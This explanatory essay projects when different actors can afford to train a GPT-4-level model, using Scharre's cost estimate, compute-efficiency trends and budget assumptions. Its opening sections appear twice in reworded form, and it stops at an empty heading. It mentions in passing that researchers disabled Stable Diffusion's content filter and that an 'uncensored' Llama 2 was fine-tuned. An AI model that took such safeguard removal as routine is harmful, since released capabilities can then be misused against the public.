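# The year in which states, companies, universities and individuals can afford to train a past frontier model

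## What the projection claims and the terms it uses

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, so a model that only a leading laboratory could once afford eventually becomes affordable for smaller companies, universities and perhaps private individuals. Paul Scharre (2024), director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated this decline for GPT-4 in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a language model, in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Scharre took $50 million as the cost of training it, and in March 2024 he projected that a model of equal performance would cost $250,000 to train in 2026.

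Scharre calculated the second figure by taking two rates of improvement from studies of past years and assuming that neither would change. He writes that the results are "not intended as predictions". They give the cost if the trends hold, and he warns that many of his assumptions may turn out to be incorrect. The $50 million is also an estimate, which he took from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The projection therefore depends on the starting cost, the two rates and the assumption that the rates persist. Now that it is 2026, readers can compare the $250,000 figure with actual training runs, but it could be correct even if no one has yet spent that amount on training such a model.

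A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. GPT-4 was one when it was released in March 2023, but newer models have overtaken it, so it is now a past frontier model. "GPT-4-level" will mean about as capable on general benchmarks (standard tests that cover many subjects) as GPT-4 was at its release, not as later versions that OpenAI sold under the same name. Scharre cites research that found language models' performance on single tasks varied a great deal, while their average over many tasks rose fairly smoothly with the computation used to train them. So two GPT-4-level models can differ widely on, say, tax law. A small model that beats GPT-4 in one specialty, as some early models for finance and coding did, is not GPT-4-level if it falls well short elsewhere.

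### Training, and the two trends that make it cheaper

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers use the model to predict each next word fragment in a text, compare the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Each arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

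Scharre uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, from 2019, which is roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The FLOP count and the $50 million cover only the final training run, which produces the model. They exclude earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the cost of data.

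Such a run gets cheaper as price-performance and algorithmic efficiency improve. Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It rises as chip makers produce faster chips for the money, and Scharre assumes that it doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given capability, and it rises as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and ways to choose data. Scharre assumes that these improvements together halve the FLOP needed every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, roughly 3.

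An older example shows the two working together. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). However, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in the conference version of the same paper that efficiency gains usually arrive as separate inventions rather than steadily. A halving time of 8.4 months is an average over these jumps, and a projection for one particular year can miss because a jump came early or late.

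### From money to performance

Pilz and his co-authors also supply the model that makes sense of projections like Scharre's. It has two steps. An actor invests *i* dollars, and price-performance converts the money into a compute budget of *b* operations:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

Algorithmic efficiency then converts the operations into performance *p*, provided that the actor has enough data:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*)

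Combining the two functions gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which relates investment to performance. Both functions improve each year, so the same investment buys more operations, and the same number of operations yields a better model.

Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a technical measure, such as a model's error in predicting text. They use "capability" more loosely, to mean a kind of problem the model can solve in the world. Performance improves gradually, but a capability may appear fairly abruptly once performance passes some threshold. "GPT-4-level" is closer to a capability than to performance in this sense, because it is based on broad benchmarks.

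As the curve improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. This is called the access effect. There is also a performance effect, which is that every actor, including the richest, gets better performance from the same budget.

Scharre's numbers can illustrate both effects. At $50 million for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a dollar bought about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2022. Four years later, at his rates, it buys about 3.7 times as many, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸, and better methods have cut the computation needed for GPT-4-level performance by a factor of about 52, to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model to that level then costs roughly $250,000, about 200 times less than in 2022, which is the access effect. The performance effect comes from applying the same factor to a fixed budget. A developer who still spent $50 million in 2026 would have 3.7 times GPT-4's computation and use it 52 times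 as efficiently. That is equivalent to nearly 200 times GPT-4's training compute with 2022 methods, at least if methods that save computation on small runs save as much on large ones.

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek built strong models with comparatively little computation, Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the same savings let OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build far more powerful models with the chips they already own. People who see only the access effect tend to miss this and conclude that cheap training makes big computing budgets pointless.

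### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor to show how a capability spreads. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a big company that puts AI into its products or a small developer on a limited budget, invests significantly but does not try to reach the frontier. A compute-limited actor is an individual, a small collaborative project or an academic group. All of them want "Capability X", which a model acquires when its performance passes a certain level.

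At time 0 nobody can train a model with Capability X. By time 1 the curve has improved enough for the large investor to do so. The others have better models than before, but these still lack Capability X. The secondary actor can train one that has it at time 2, and even the individual can afford the computation at time 3. By then the large investor's models are far past Capability X and may have a Capability Y that nobody else can yet produce.

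The projection depends on three simplifications, which the paper states: each actor's spending stays constant, every actor benefits equally from improvements, and actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. None of these is true. Spending at the top has risen steeply (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million), which widens the leader's advantage but does not delay the individual. Unequal access to improvements does delay the individual. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4, and if the best methods stay inside a few companies, outsiders must train with older methods that cost more. The last simplification fails whenever a developer lets others use its model, because an individual can then use its capabilities before time 3.

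Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to show the order of events, so Times 1, 2 and 3 do not stand for particular years. They made no claim about the slopes. Turning the order into dates requires a starting cost, a rate of decline and a reference budget for each class of actor, which is the amount such an actor is assumed to be able to spend on one final training run. The affordability year is the year in which the projected cost falls to that amount.

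### Whether the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep a performance advantage unless performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, for example, and a bigger budget has bought little there since. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that something like this will happen to language models in general. They compare a developer who spends a constant $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, and give both the same improvements in chips and methods. The measure is training loss, the error in predicting text, which falls towards a floor as computation grows:

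*L*(*C*) = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is the computation, adjusted for better methods. The rich developer's lead grows at first. But the part of the error that computation can remove shrinks for both developers, so the gap between them peaks and then falls towards zero. For a budget like GPT-2's in 2019, the gap peaks in the early to middle 2020s under this formula.

The formula is better developed than the evidence for it. Gundlach and colleagues had no direct estimates of training compute for the models they compared, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn from their own generated data or by trial and error, because it assumes that models imitate a fixed body of human text.

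A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two co-authors, narrowed the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow growth. In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants short pieces of code to be correct is eventually served about as well by the cheap model as by the expensive one, because no model can be correct more than 100% of the time. A second engineer, who wants a model to finish the longest possible task with tolerable reliability, continues to benefit from more computation.

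This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it leaves open which kind of measure fits any given danger.

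## What the projection claims and the terms it uses

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, so smaller companies, universities and perhaps private individuals can eventually afford to train a model that once only a leading laboratory could. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated this decline for GPT-4 in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a language model, in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Scharre took $50 million as the cost of training it, and in March 2024 he projected that a model of equal performance would cost $250,000 to train in 2026.

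Scharre calculated the second figure by taking two rates of improvement from studies of past years and assuming that neither would change. He writes that the results are "not intended as predictions". They show what the cost would be if the trends held, and he warns that many of his assumptions may be incorrect. The $50 million is also an estimate, which he took from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The projection therefore depends on the starting cost, the two rates, and the assumption that the rates persist. Now that 2026 has arrived, the figure can be compared with actual training runs. But even if nobody has spent $250,000 on training such a model, that amount might still be enough.

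A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. GPT-4 was one when it was released in March 2023, but newer models have overtaken it, so it is now a past frontier model. "GPT-4-level" means about as capable as the original release, not later versions under the same name, on general benchmarks (standard tests that cover many subjects). Scharre cites work by Owen, who found that language models' performance on single tasks varied a great deal, while their average over many tasks rose fairly smoothly with the computation used to train them. Two GPT-4-level models can therefore differ widely on a single subject such as tax law. A model can also beat GPT-4 in one specialty without being GPT-4-level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) mentions small models that beat GPT-4 in finance or coding but fell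 well short of it on general benchmarks.

### Training, and the two trends that make it cheaper

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word fragment with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The whole process consists of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

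Scharre uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a figure of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is about one ten-thousandth as much. Both the FLOP count and the $50 million cover only the final training run, which produces the model, and exclude earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the cost of data.

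Improvements in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency both lower the price of such a run. Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys, and Scharre assumes that it doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given capability. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and ways to choose data. Scharre assumes that these improvements halve the FLOP requirement every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of roughly 3.

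An older example shows the two working together. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. However, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, point out that efficiency gains usually arrive as separate inventions rather than steadily. A halving time of 8.4 months is an average over these jumps, so a projection for a particular year can miss because a jump came early or late.

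### From money to performance

The same paper supplies a model that makes sense of projections like Scharre's. It has two steps. An actor invests *i* dollars, and price-performance converts the money into a compute budget of *b* operations:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

Algorithmic efficiency then converts the operations into performance *p*, provided that the actor has enough data:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*)

Substituting *f*ₕ into *f*ₐ gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which relates investment directly to performance. Both functions improve with time, so each year the same investment buys more operations and the same number of operations yields a better model.

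Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a technical measure, such as the error a model makes in predicting text. They use "capability" more loosely, to mean a kind of problem the model can solve in the world. Performance improves gradually, but a capability may appear rather abruptly once performance passes some threshold. "GPT-4-level" is closer to a capability than to performance in these terms, because it is based on broad benchmarks.

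The improving curve has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance for everyone, including the richest actor.

Scharre's numbers illustrate both effects. At $50 million for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a dollar bought about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2022. Four years later, at his rates, it buys about 3.7 times as many, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Over the same four years, better methods cut the computation needed for GPT-4-level performance by a factor of about 52, to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training such a model in 2026 would therefore cost roughly $250,000, which is the access effect. A developer who still spent $50 million in 2026 would have 3.7 times GPT-4's computation and would use it 52 times as efficiently. That is equivalent to nearly 200 times GPT-4's training compute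 with the methods of 2022, assuming that methods that save computation on small runs save as much on large ones.

After the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its models cheaper to train, Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the same savings let OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build far more powerful models with the chips they already have. People who consider only the access effect may miss this and conclude that cheap training makes big computing budgets pointless.

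### Three actors and one capability

To show how a capability spreads, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor. A large compute investor spends heavily to push the frontier forward. A secondary actor invests significantly but does not compete at the frontier, such as a big company that puts AI into its products or a small developer on a limited budget. A compute-limited actor is an individual, a small collaborative project or an academic group. They trace the spread of "Capability X", which a model acquires when its performance passes a certain level.

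At time 0 nobody can train a model with Capability X. By time 1 the curve has improved enough for the large investor to train one. The others can train better models than before, but not yet ones with Capability X. The secondary actor can do so at time 2, and at time 3 even the individual can afford the computation. By then the large investor's models are far past Capability X and may have a Capability Y that nobody else can yet produce.

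The paper openly makes three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, every actor benefits equally from improvements, and actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. None of these holds in practice. Spending by the leading developers has risen steeply (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million), which widens their advantage but doesn't delay the individual. Unequal access to improvements does delay the individual. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, and if the best methods stay inside a few companies, outsiders must use older ones that make training more expensive. When a developer lets others use its model, the individual can have that model's capabilities before time 3.

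Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to show the order of events and made no claim about the slopes, so Times 1, 2 and 3 do not correspond to specific years. Turning the order into dates requires a starting cost, a rate of decline and a reference budget for each class of actor. The reference budget is the assumed amount that an actor of that class can spend on one final training run. The affordability year is the year in which the projected cost falls to the reference budget.

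### Whether the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep a performance advantage unless performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, for example, and further progress there hardly matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that something similar will happen to language models in general. They compare a developer who spends a constant $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, and give both the same improvements in chips and methods. Their measure is loss, the error in predicting text, which falls towards a floor as computation grows:

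*L*(*C*) = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is the computation, adjusted for better methods. The rich developer's lead grows at first, then shrinks towards zero, because the part of the error that computation can remove shrinks for both developers. For a budget like that of GPT-2 in 2019, the formula gives a peak in the early to middle 2020s.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Gundlach and colleagues had no estimates of training compute for the models they compared, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument covers models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because it assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text.

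A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers and two co-authors, narrowed the claim. It proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow growth. In the paper's example, one software engineer wants short pieces of code to be correct. Correctness can't exceed 100%, so the cheaper model eventually serves about as well as the more expensive one. Another engineer wants a model that can finish the longest possible tasks with tolerable reliability, and more computation keeps increasing the length of task it can finish.

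The affordability year follows from the access effect alone, so it is the same whichever side of this dispute is right. The dispute matters for estimating how much stronger the leaders' models will be in that year.

### Training a model and using one

An actor who cannot train a GPT-4-level model may still be able to use one. Some developers keep the model on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets them block misuse. Others publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot take back. Scharre observes that Chinese laboratories have no need to train large models if they can download trained ones.

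Running a model also costs money, since every answer takes computation, but Gundlach and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate calculation. On the slowest estimate they found, the price of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, so people who only want to use a strong model can afford to do so sooner than people who want to train one.

Most individuals can therefore use a GPT-4-level model before their affordability year, often through open-weight models. From that year on, a developer can no longer keep the capability from them by keeping its parameters private. Scharre argues that as training gets cheaper, it becomes more likely that someone who can pay for a training run is also willing to publish the result. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, cost $600,000 to train. Stability AI released it openly, and researchers soon disabled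 its content filter. After a release like that, others can use the capability without paying to train a model themselves.

### Who needs the date

The date matters most to those who have to oversee dangerous models or defend against them. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the short time between a large investor's development of a new capability and the point when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. During this period, a government can require a handful of companies to test their models and report the results, and the companies can agree to pause if necessary. All of this gets harder as more actors gain the capability. Fogelson and colleagues write that if capabilities spread very widely, regulation may need the compliance of many actors, or enforcement through the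 hardware itself, which would take new technology and a good deal of political will.

Defenders need the window to find and repair software flaws with the leaders' stronger models before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, or to put checks on the laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA that an attacker would need. A ministry will plan this work differently if it expects to have ten years rather than three. In some fields, a stronger model may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, for which even a very capable model may not easily find a cure. They argue that governments may have to slow the spread of AI capabilities in such cases, and would have to start early.

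The cost of training a general-purpose model is a poor guide to the dangers of some specialised ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. The price of computation was therefore a low barrier to training tools of that size from the start. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in making weapons.

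## Fixing the starting cost and each actor's budget

OpenAI has not published an itemised cost for GPT-4, so outsiders estimate the total number of hours the chips ran and multiply it by the hourly price of a chip.

### From operations to dollars

The estimate takes two steps:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips are sometimes idle until data arrives or other chips finish. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

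OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists the chip's peak speed as 312 × 10¹² FLOP per second. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page of leaked and unconfirmed details, puts utilisation at 32% to 36%. At 35%, each chip would have performed about 1.09 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3.9 × 10¹⁷ per hour, so the full 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 53 million chip-hours. The run would then have cost $53 million at $1.00 per chip-hour, the price the leak assumes, or $80 million at $1.50, a price from a survey of startups and larger companies in SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, an industry analysis published shortly before GPT-4's release.

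The FLOP count is the least certain of these inputs. Scharre quotes a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, which alone would put the run anywhere between 28 and 99 million chip-hours. When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of word fragments it was trained on, anyone can estimate the computation as 6 × parameters × word fragments. Epoch AI did this for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and rates the result "high-precision". For GPT-4 there are only leaks, of about 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion fragments. According to the leaks, GPT-4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one fragment. The formula matches the accepted FLOP figure if about 270 billion parameters were active at a time. Counting all 1.8 trillion gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times that figure.

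Epoch instead estimated GPT-4's computation from the hardware and the length of the run, and rates the result "low-precision". Dividing that estimate by the speed of the chips therefore largely reverses Epoch's calculation. The leaked details imply a similar total (25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days is 54 to 60 million chip-hours), but this is weak confirmation because the leak and the estimate probably share a source. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) takes the same 90 to 100 days from Epoch's database. The cost of newer models is no easier to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch starts from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, so the highest possible total in chip-hours is more than four times the lowest.

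Utilisation matters less. According to the leak, GPT-4's utilisation was low partly because failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The BigScience collaboration reached 48% on the same type of chip when it trained BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter language model, and SemiAnalysis puts the practical ceiling at about 60%. At 48%, GPT-4 would have needed 39 million chip-hours and cost $39 million to $58 million. Someone who repeats the run with fewer breakdowns can therefore save about a quarter of the cost without newer methods or chips.

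Hourly prices for small clusters don't show what it would cost to rent one large enough to train GPT-4 in a few months. SemiAnalysis's baseline of $1.50 an hour is for a cluster of 256 chips, which would have needed about 24 years to train GPT-4. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, listed the A100 at $1.36 an hour, but only for customers who committed to three years. A customer who rented 25,000 chips on those terms would owe almost $900 million and would need them for GPT-4 for just over three months. The lower rate therefore suits an actor that can keep using the chips after the run ends. Any other actor would have to find a provider willing to rent out a very large cluster for only a few months.

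### Why the published figures differ

Scharre's estimate of $50 million has a 90% confidence interval of $30 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch, later estimated $40 million. The *AI Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a figure of $78 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Meyer's *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024). *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts it as high as $500 million.

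The estimates differ mostly in what they count. The $40 million covers the value that OpenAI's hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity. Stanford HAI used the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company, which also covers the provider's other costs and its profit. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gives results about twice as high on average. Altman gave no breakdown, and Scharre suspects that his figure includes earlier experiments. That would be consistent with Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $90 million for the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development, before salaries. The half-billion estimate includes even more. It relies on leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022, which must have paid for much besides GPT-4.

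The $40 million is worth working through, because it shows how an owner's cost can be so far below the price of the machines. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers, which brings it to about $31,000. At that price 25,000 chips cost roughly $770 million, close to their own estimate of $800 million for GPT-4's hardware. They then assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, about 28% a year. By the time the run started, in about May 2022, each chip was worth some $17,400. The run took 53 million chip-hours, which is the same as 6,100 chips for a year. Their formula is

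cost ≈ starting value per chip × chip-years × 0.32

where 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss when one applies it continuously. This gives about $34 million, and electricity and a slightly higher count of chip-hours would account for the rest.

The choice of method matters even more for a company that makes its own chips. Stanford HAI estimates that renting the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra would have cost $191 million. Cottier and colleagues put the same run at $30 million, because they estimate that Google's chips cost it only about $5,000 each.

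Few developers have disclosed both their chip-hours and their spending, so either method is hard to test. BLOOM's final run took 1.16 million A100-hours. It used 37% of the project's energy, and if it also used 37% of the project's €3 million grant, it cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues' ownership method gives $0.8 million for this run and their rental method $2 million. For OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3, the cost inferred from the training log is $1.98 million, while the ownership method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. The ownership method was closer for BLOOM and the rental method for OPT, but two cases are too few to choose between them. No estimate was off by more than a factor of three.

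For a projection about outsiders, the rental price is in principle the better guide, because a university or a mid-size firm would rent and has no access to the internal rates that Microsoft gave OpenAI. Scharre makes the related point that "cost-to-whom" is particularly relevant to his analysis. His $50 million is close to the low end of the rental range and remains a reasonable starting figure, though a newcomer in 2022 would probably have paid more.

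### What an error in the starting cost is worth

At Scharre's two rates, better chips halve the cost once every 25.2 months, and better methods halve it three times in the same period. Together, that is four halvings in 25.2 months, or one every 6.3 months. If GPT-4 cost twice as much as Scharre thought, the cost must halve one more time to reach any given budget, so every actor would have to wait another 6.3 months to afford it.

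The disputes over GPT-4's cost have a fairly small effect on the dates. Starting from $40 million instead of $50 million brings every date forward by two months, while starting from $80 million delays them by a little over four months and Altman's $100 million by half a year. Cottier and colleagues' error margin is wider than the gap between most of the published figures. They think the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times an estimate of this kind, which here means $12 million to $160 million. Moving from one end of that range to the other still shifts the dates by only about two years.

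The date shifts more if a government insists on owning the machines, whether for secrecy or because no foreign provider will serve it. It then needs something like the $800 million purchase price. That is 16 times Scharre's figure, so the cost has to halve four more times, which delays the date by just over two years if the government wants to finish as quickly as OpenAI did. A smaller cluster would be cheaper but slower. The government would also still own the chips afterwards, so most of the $800 million is an investment in reusable hardware.

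### What each actor can spend

An error in the budget moves the date by the same rule, so a budget ten times too high makes the date 21 months too early. Budgets are also much less certain than GPT-4's cost. Few organisations announce how much they could spend on a single training run, so the reference budgets are round assumptions of $100 million for a state programme, $10 million for a mid-size firm, $1 million for a university and $10,000 for an individual. The evidence is weakest for the individual budget.

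States' budgets differ the most. Scharre notes that the Manhattan Project cost the United States more than $30 billion in 2022 dollars and that the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion a year at its peak. He also cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a major country might eventually spend up to 1% of its gross domestic product on training runs, which for the United States would be about $230 billion. A large state could therefore afford far more than $100 million, but for a country with a $10 billion economy, $100 million would be the whole 1%.

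The reference budget is meant to describe a government that takes AI seriously without treating it as a wartime priority. The training run for Metabrain, a model from Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company Aramco, roughly fits that description. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute. At the A100 prices above, that would have cost $28 million to $42 million. However, how much a state can afford is a poor guide to how much it will approve. When Scharre wrote in March 2024, the United States was launching a pilot programme to give academics computing time but had not yet fully funded the effort.

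The $10 million budget for a mid-size firm lies between two levels of spending. The lower is one or two million dollars, which fairly ordinary technology companies could afford. Before GPT-4's release, MosaicML offered to train a model of GPT-3's quality for less than $500,000, and one with 70 billion parameters for about $2.5 million. SemiAnalysis, which had done research for venture investors, knew of 21 startups and 11 major corporations that were training models large enough to match GPT-3 in theory. The higher is the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic is much larger than a mid-size firm, with investments of $2 billion from Google and $4 billion from Amazon.

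The chip-hour formula can also understate what a customer pays. SemiAnalysis calculated that the computing alone for the larger model would cost $1.75 million, but MosaicML charged about 40% more for a service that included the software and much of the engineering. The estimate for a firm without its own specialists should include a similar margin, which delays the date it can afford the model by about three months.

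BLOOM is the best basis for estimating a university's budget. Its final run cost about $1.2 million under a grant of €3 million, and the rest of the grant went on smaller models and experiments. A project with a final run of $1 million would therefore need more than $2 million in total, which is a large grant for one academic group but plausible for a university or several working together. A single laboratory usually has less. One server with eight A100s cost about $200,000 in 2020, and a laboratory with only that much to spend would wait 15 months longer than the university.

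Counts of finished models are weak evidence of these budgets. Stanford HAI counted 15 notable models from academia in 2023, compared with 51 from industry and 21 from collaborations between the two. Universities evidently still train models that other researchers consider important, but the count includes small ones. Stanford HAI credits Berkeley with three foundation models (large, general-purpose models) that year and Stanford with two. It cites rising training costs as one reason academia and government have fallen behind.

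The $10,000 budget for an individual is little more than a guess at what an enthusiast might spend on a serious project. It is less than the price of one A100, which still sold for $12,500 in 2022. At rental prices of $1.00 to $1.50 per chip-hour, it would have bought 6,700 to 10,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 to 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Gundlach and colleagues gave the low-budget developer in their model only $1,000, and a person with that budget waits 21 months longer than one with $10,000. Many hobbyist projects cost even less because they adapt an existing model. Scharre mentions an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that took 19 hours of training, at marginal cost. Some rich individuals could have paid for GPT-4 outright in 2022, so for this purpose they belong with firms or states.

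The ranges in this table are rough, and the computing column uses A100s at 35% utilisation and the same rental prices.

| Actor | Reference budget | Range within the class | Computing it bought in 2022 | Fall needed from $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | $100 million | Well under $100 million to tens of billions | 2.6–3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Mid-size firm | $10 million | $0.5 million to $50 million | 2.6–3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5-fold |
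| University | $1 million | $0.2 million (one laboratory) to $3 million (a collaboration) | 2.6–3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 50-fold |
| Individual | $10,000 | $1,000 upwards | 2.6–3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5,000-fold |

The state could already afford the model in the year OpenAI trained it, because its budget exceeded the estimated cost. This holds only if the government could have rented the chips and hired people able to run them. Scharre thinks a shortage of such people keeps many actors out even when they have the money.

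For a mid-size firm, the rest of the project can cost more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses about 2.2 times the computing of its final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost. At those proportions, a firm that spends $10 million on the final run would need $30 million to $45 million for the whole project.

### Whether budgets grow

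The reference budgets stay constant in 2022 dollars, the unit Scharre uses, so in nominal terms they rise only with inflation. Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of the largest training runs grew much faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). OpenAI's fundraising also grew, from $1 billion in 2019 to $10 billion in 2023.

There is much less reason to expect such growth from a university department or a private person. Modest growth would also change little. At Scharre's rates, the cost falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year, so a budget that grows by 10% a year in real terms shortens the wait by about 7%. Only an actor that raised its spending as fast as the leading laboratories did would shorten the wait substantially, by about 40%. Some startups may have done this when investors were eager, so assuming a constant budget is more likely to give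 too late a date for companies than for universities or individuals.

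## Estimating how fast computing gets cheaper

If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, as Scharre assumes, a dollar buys 2^(1/2.1) = 1.39 times as much computation each year as the year before. This rate is based mostly on chip purchase prices, but universities and mid-size firms usually rent chips, and rents rose in 2026.

Price-performance has a purchase version and a rental version:

purchase measure = peak operations per second ÷ price of the chip

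rental measure = peak operations per second × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 in 2025 for an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. An owner who writes it off over two years pays $1.48 an hour. Rent also has to cover the provider's other costs and profit, and providers can charge more when chips are scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A new renter in March therefore got 28% less computation per dollar than one in October, while someone who had bought the chip in October paid nothing extra. Competition between providers should keep purchase prices and rents roughly in line over many years, but they can move in opposite directions for a year or two.

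### Estimates from purchase prices

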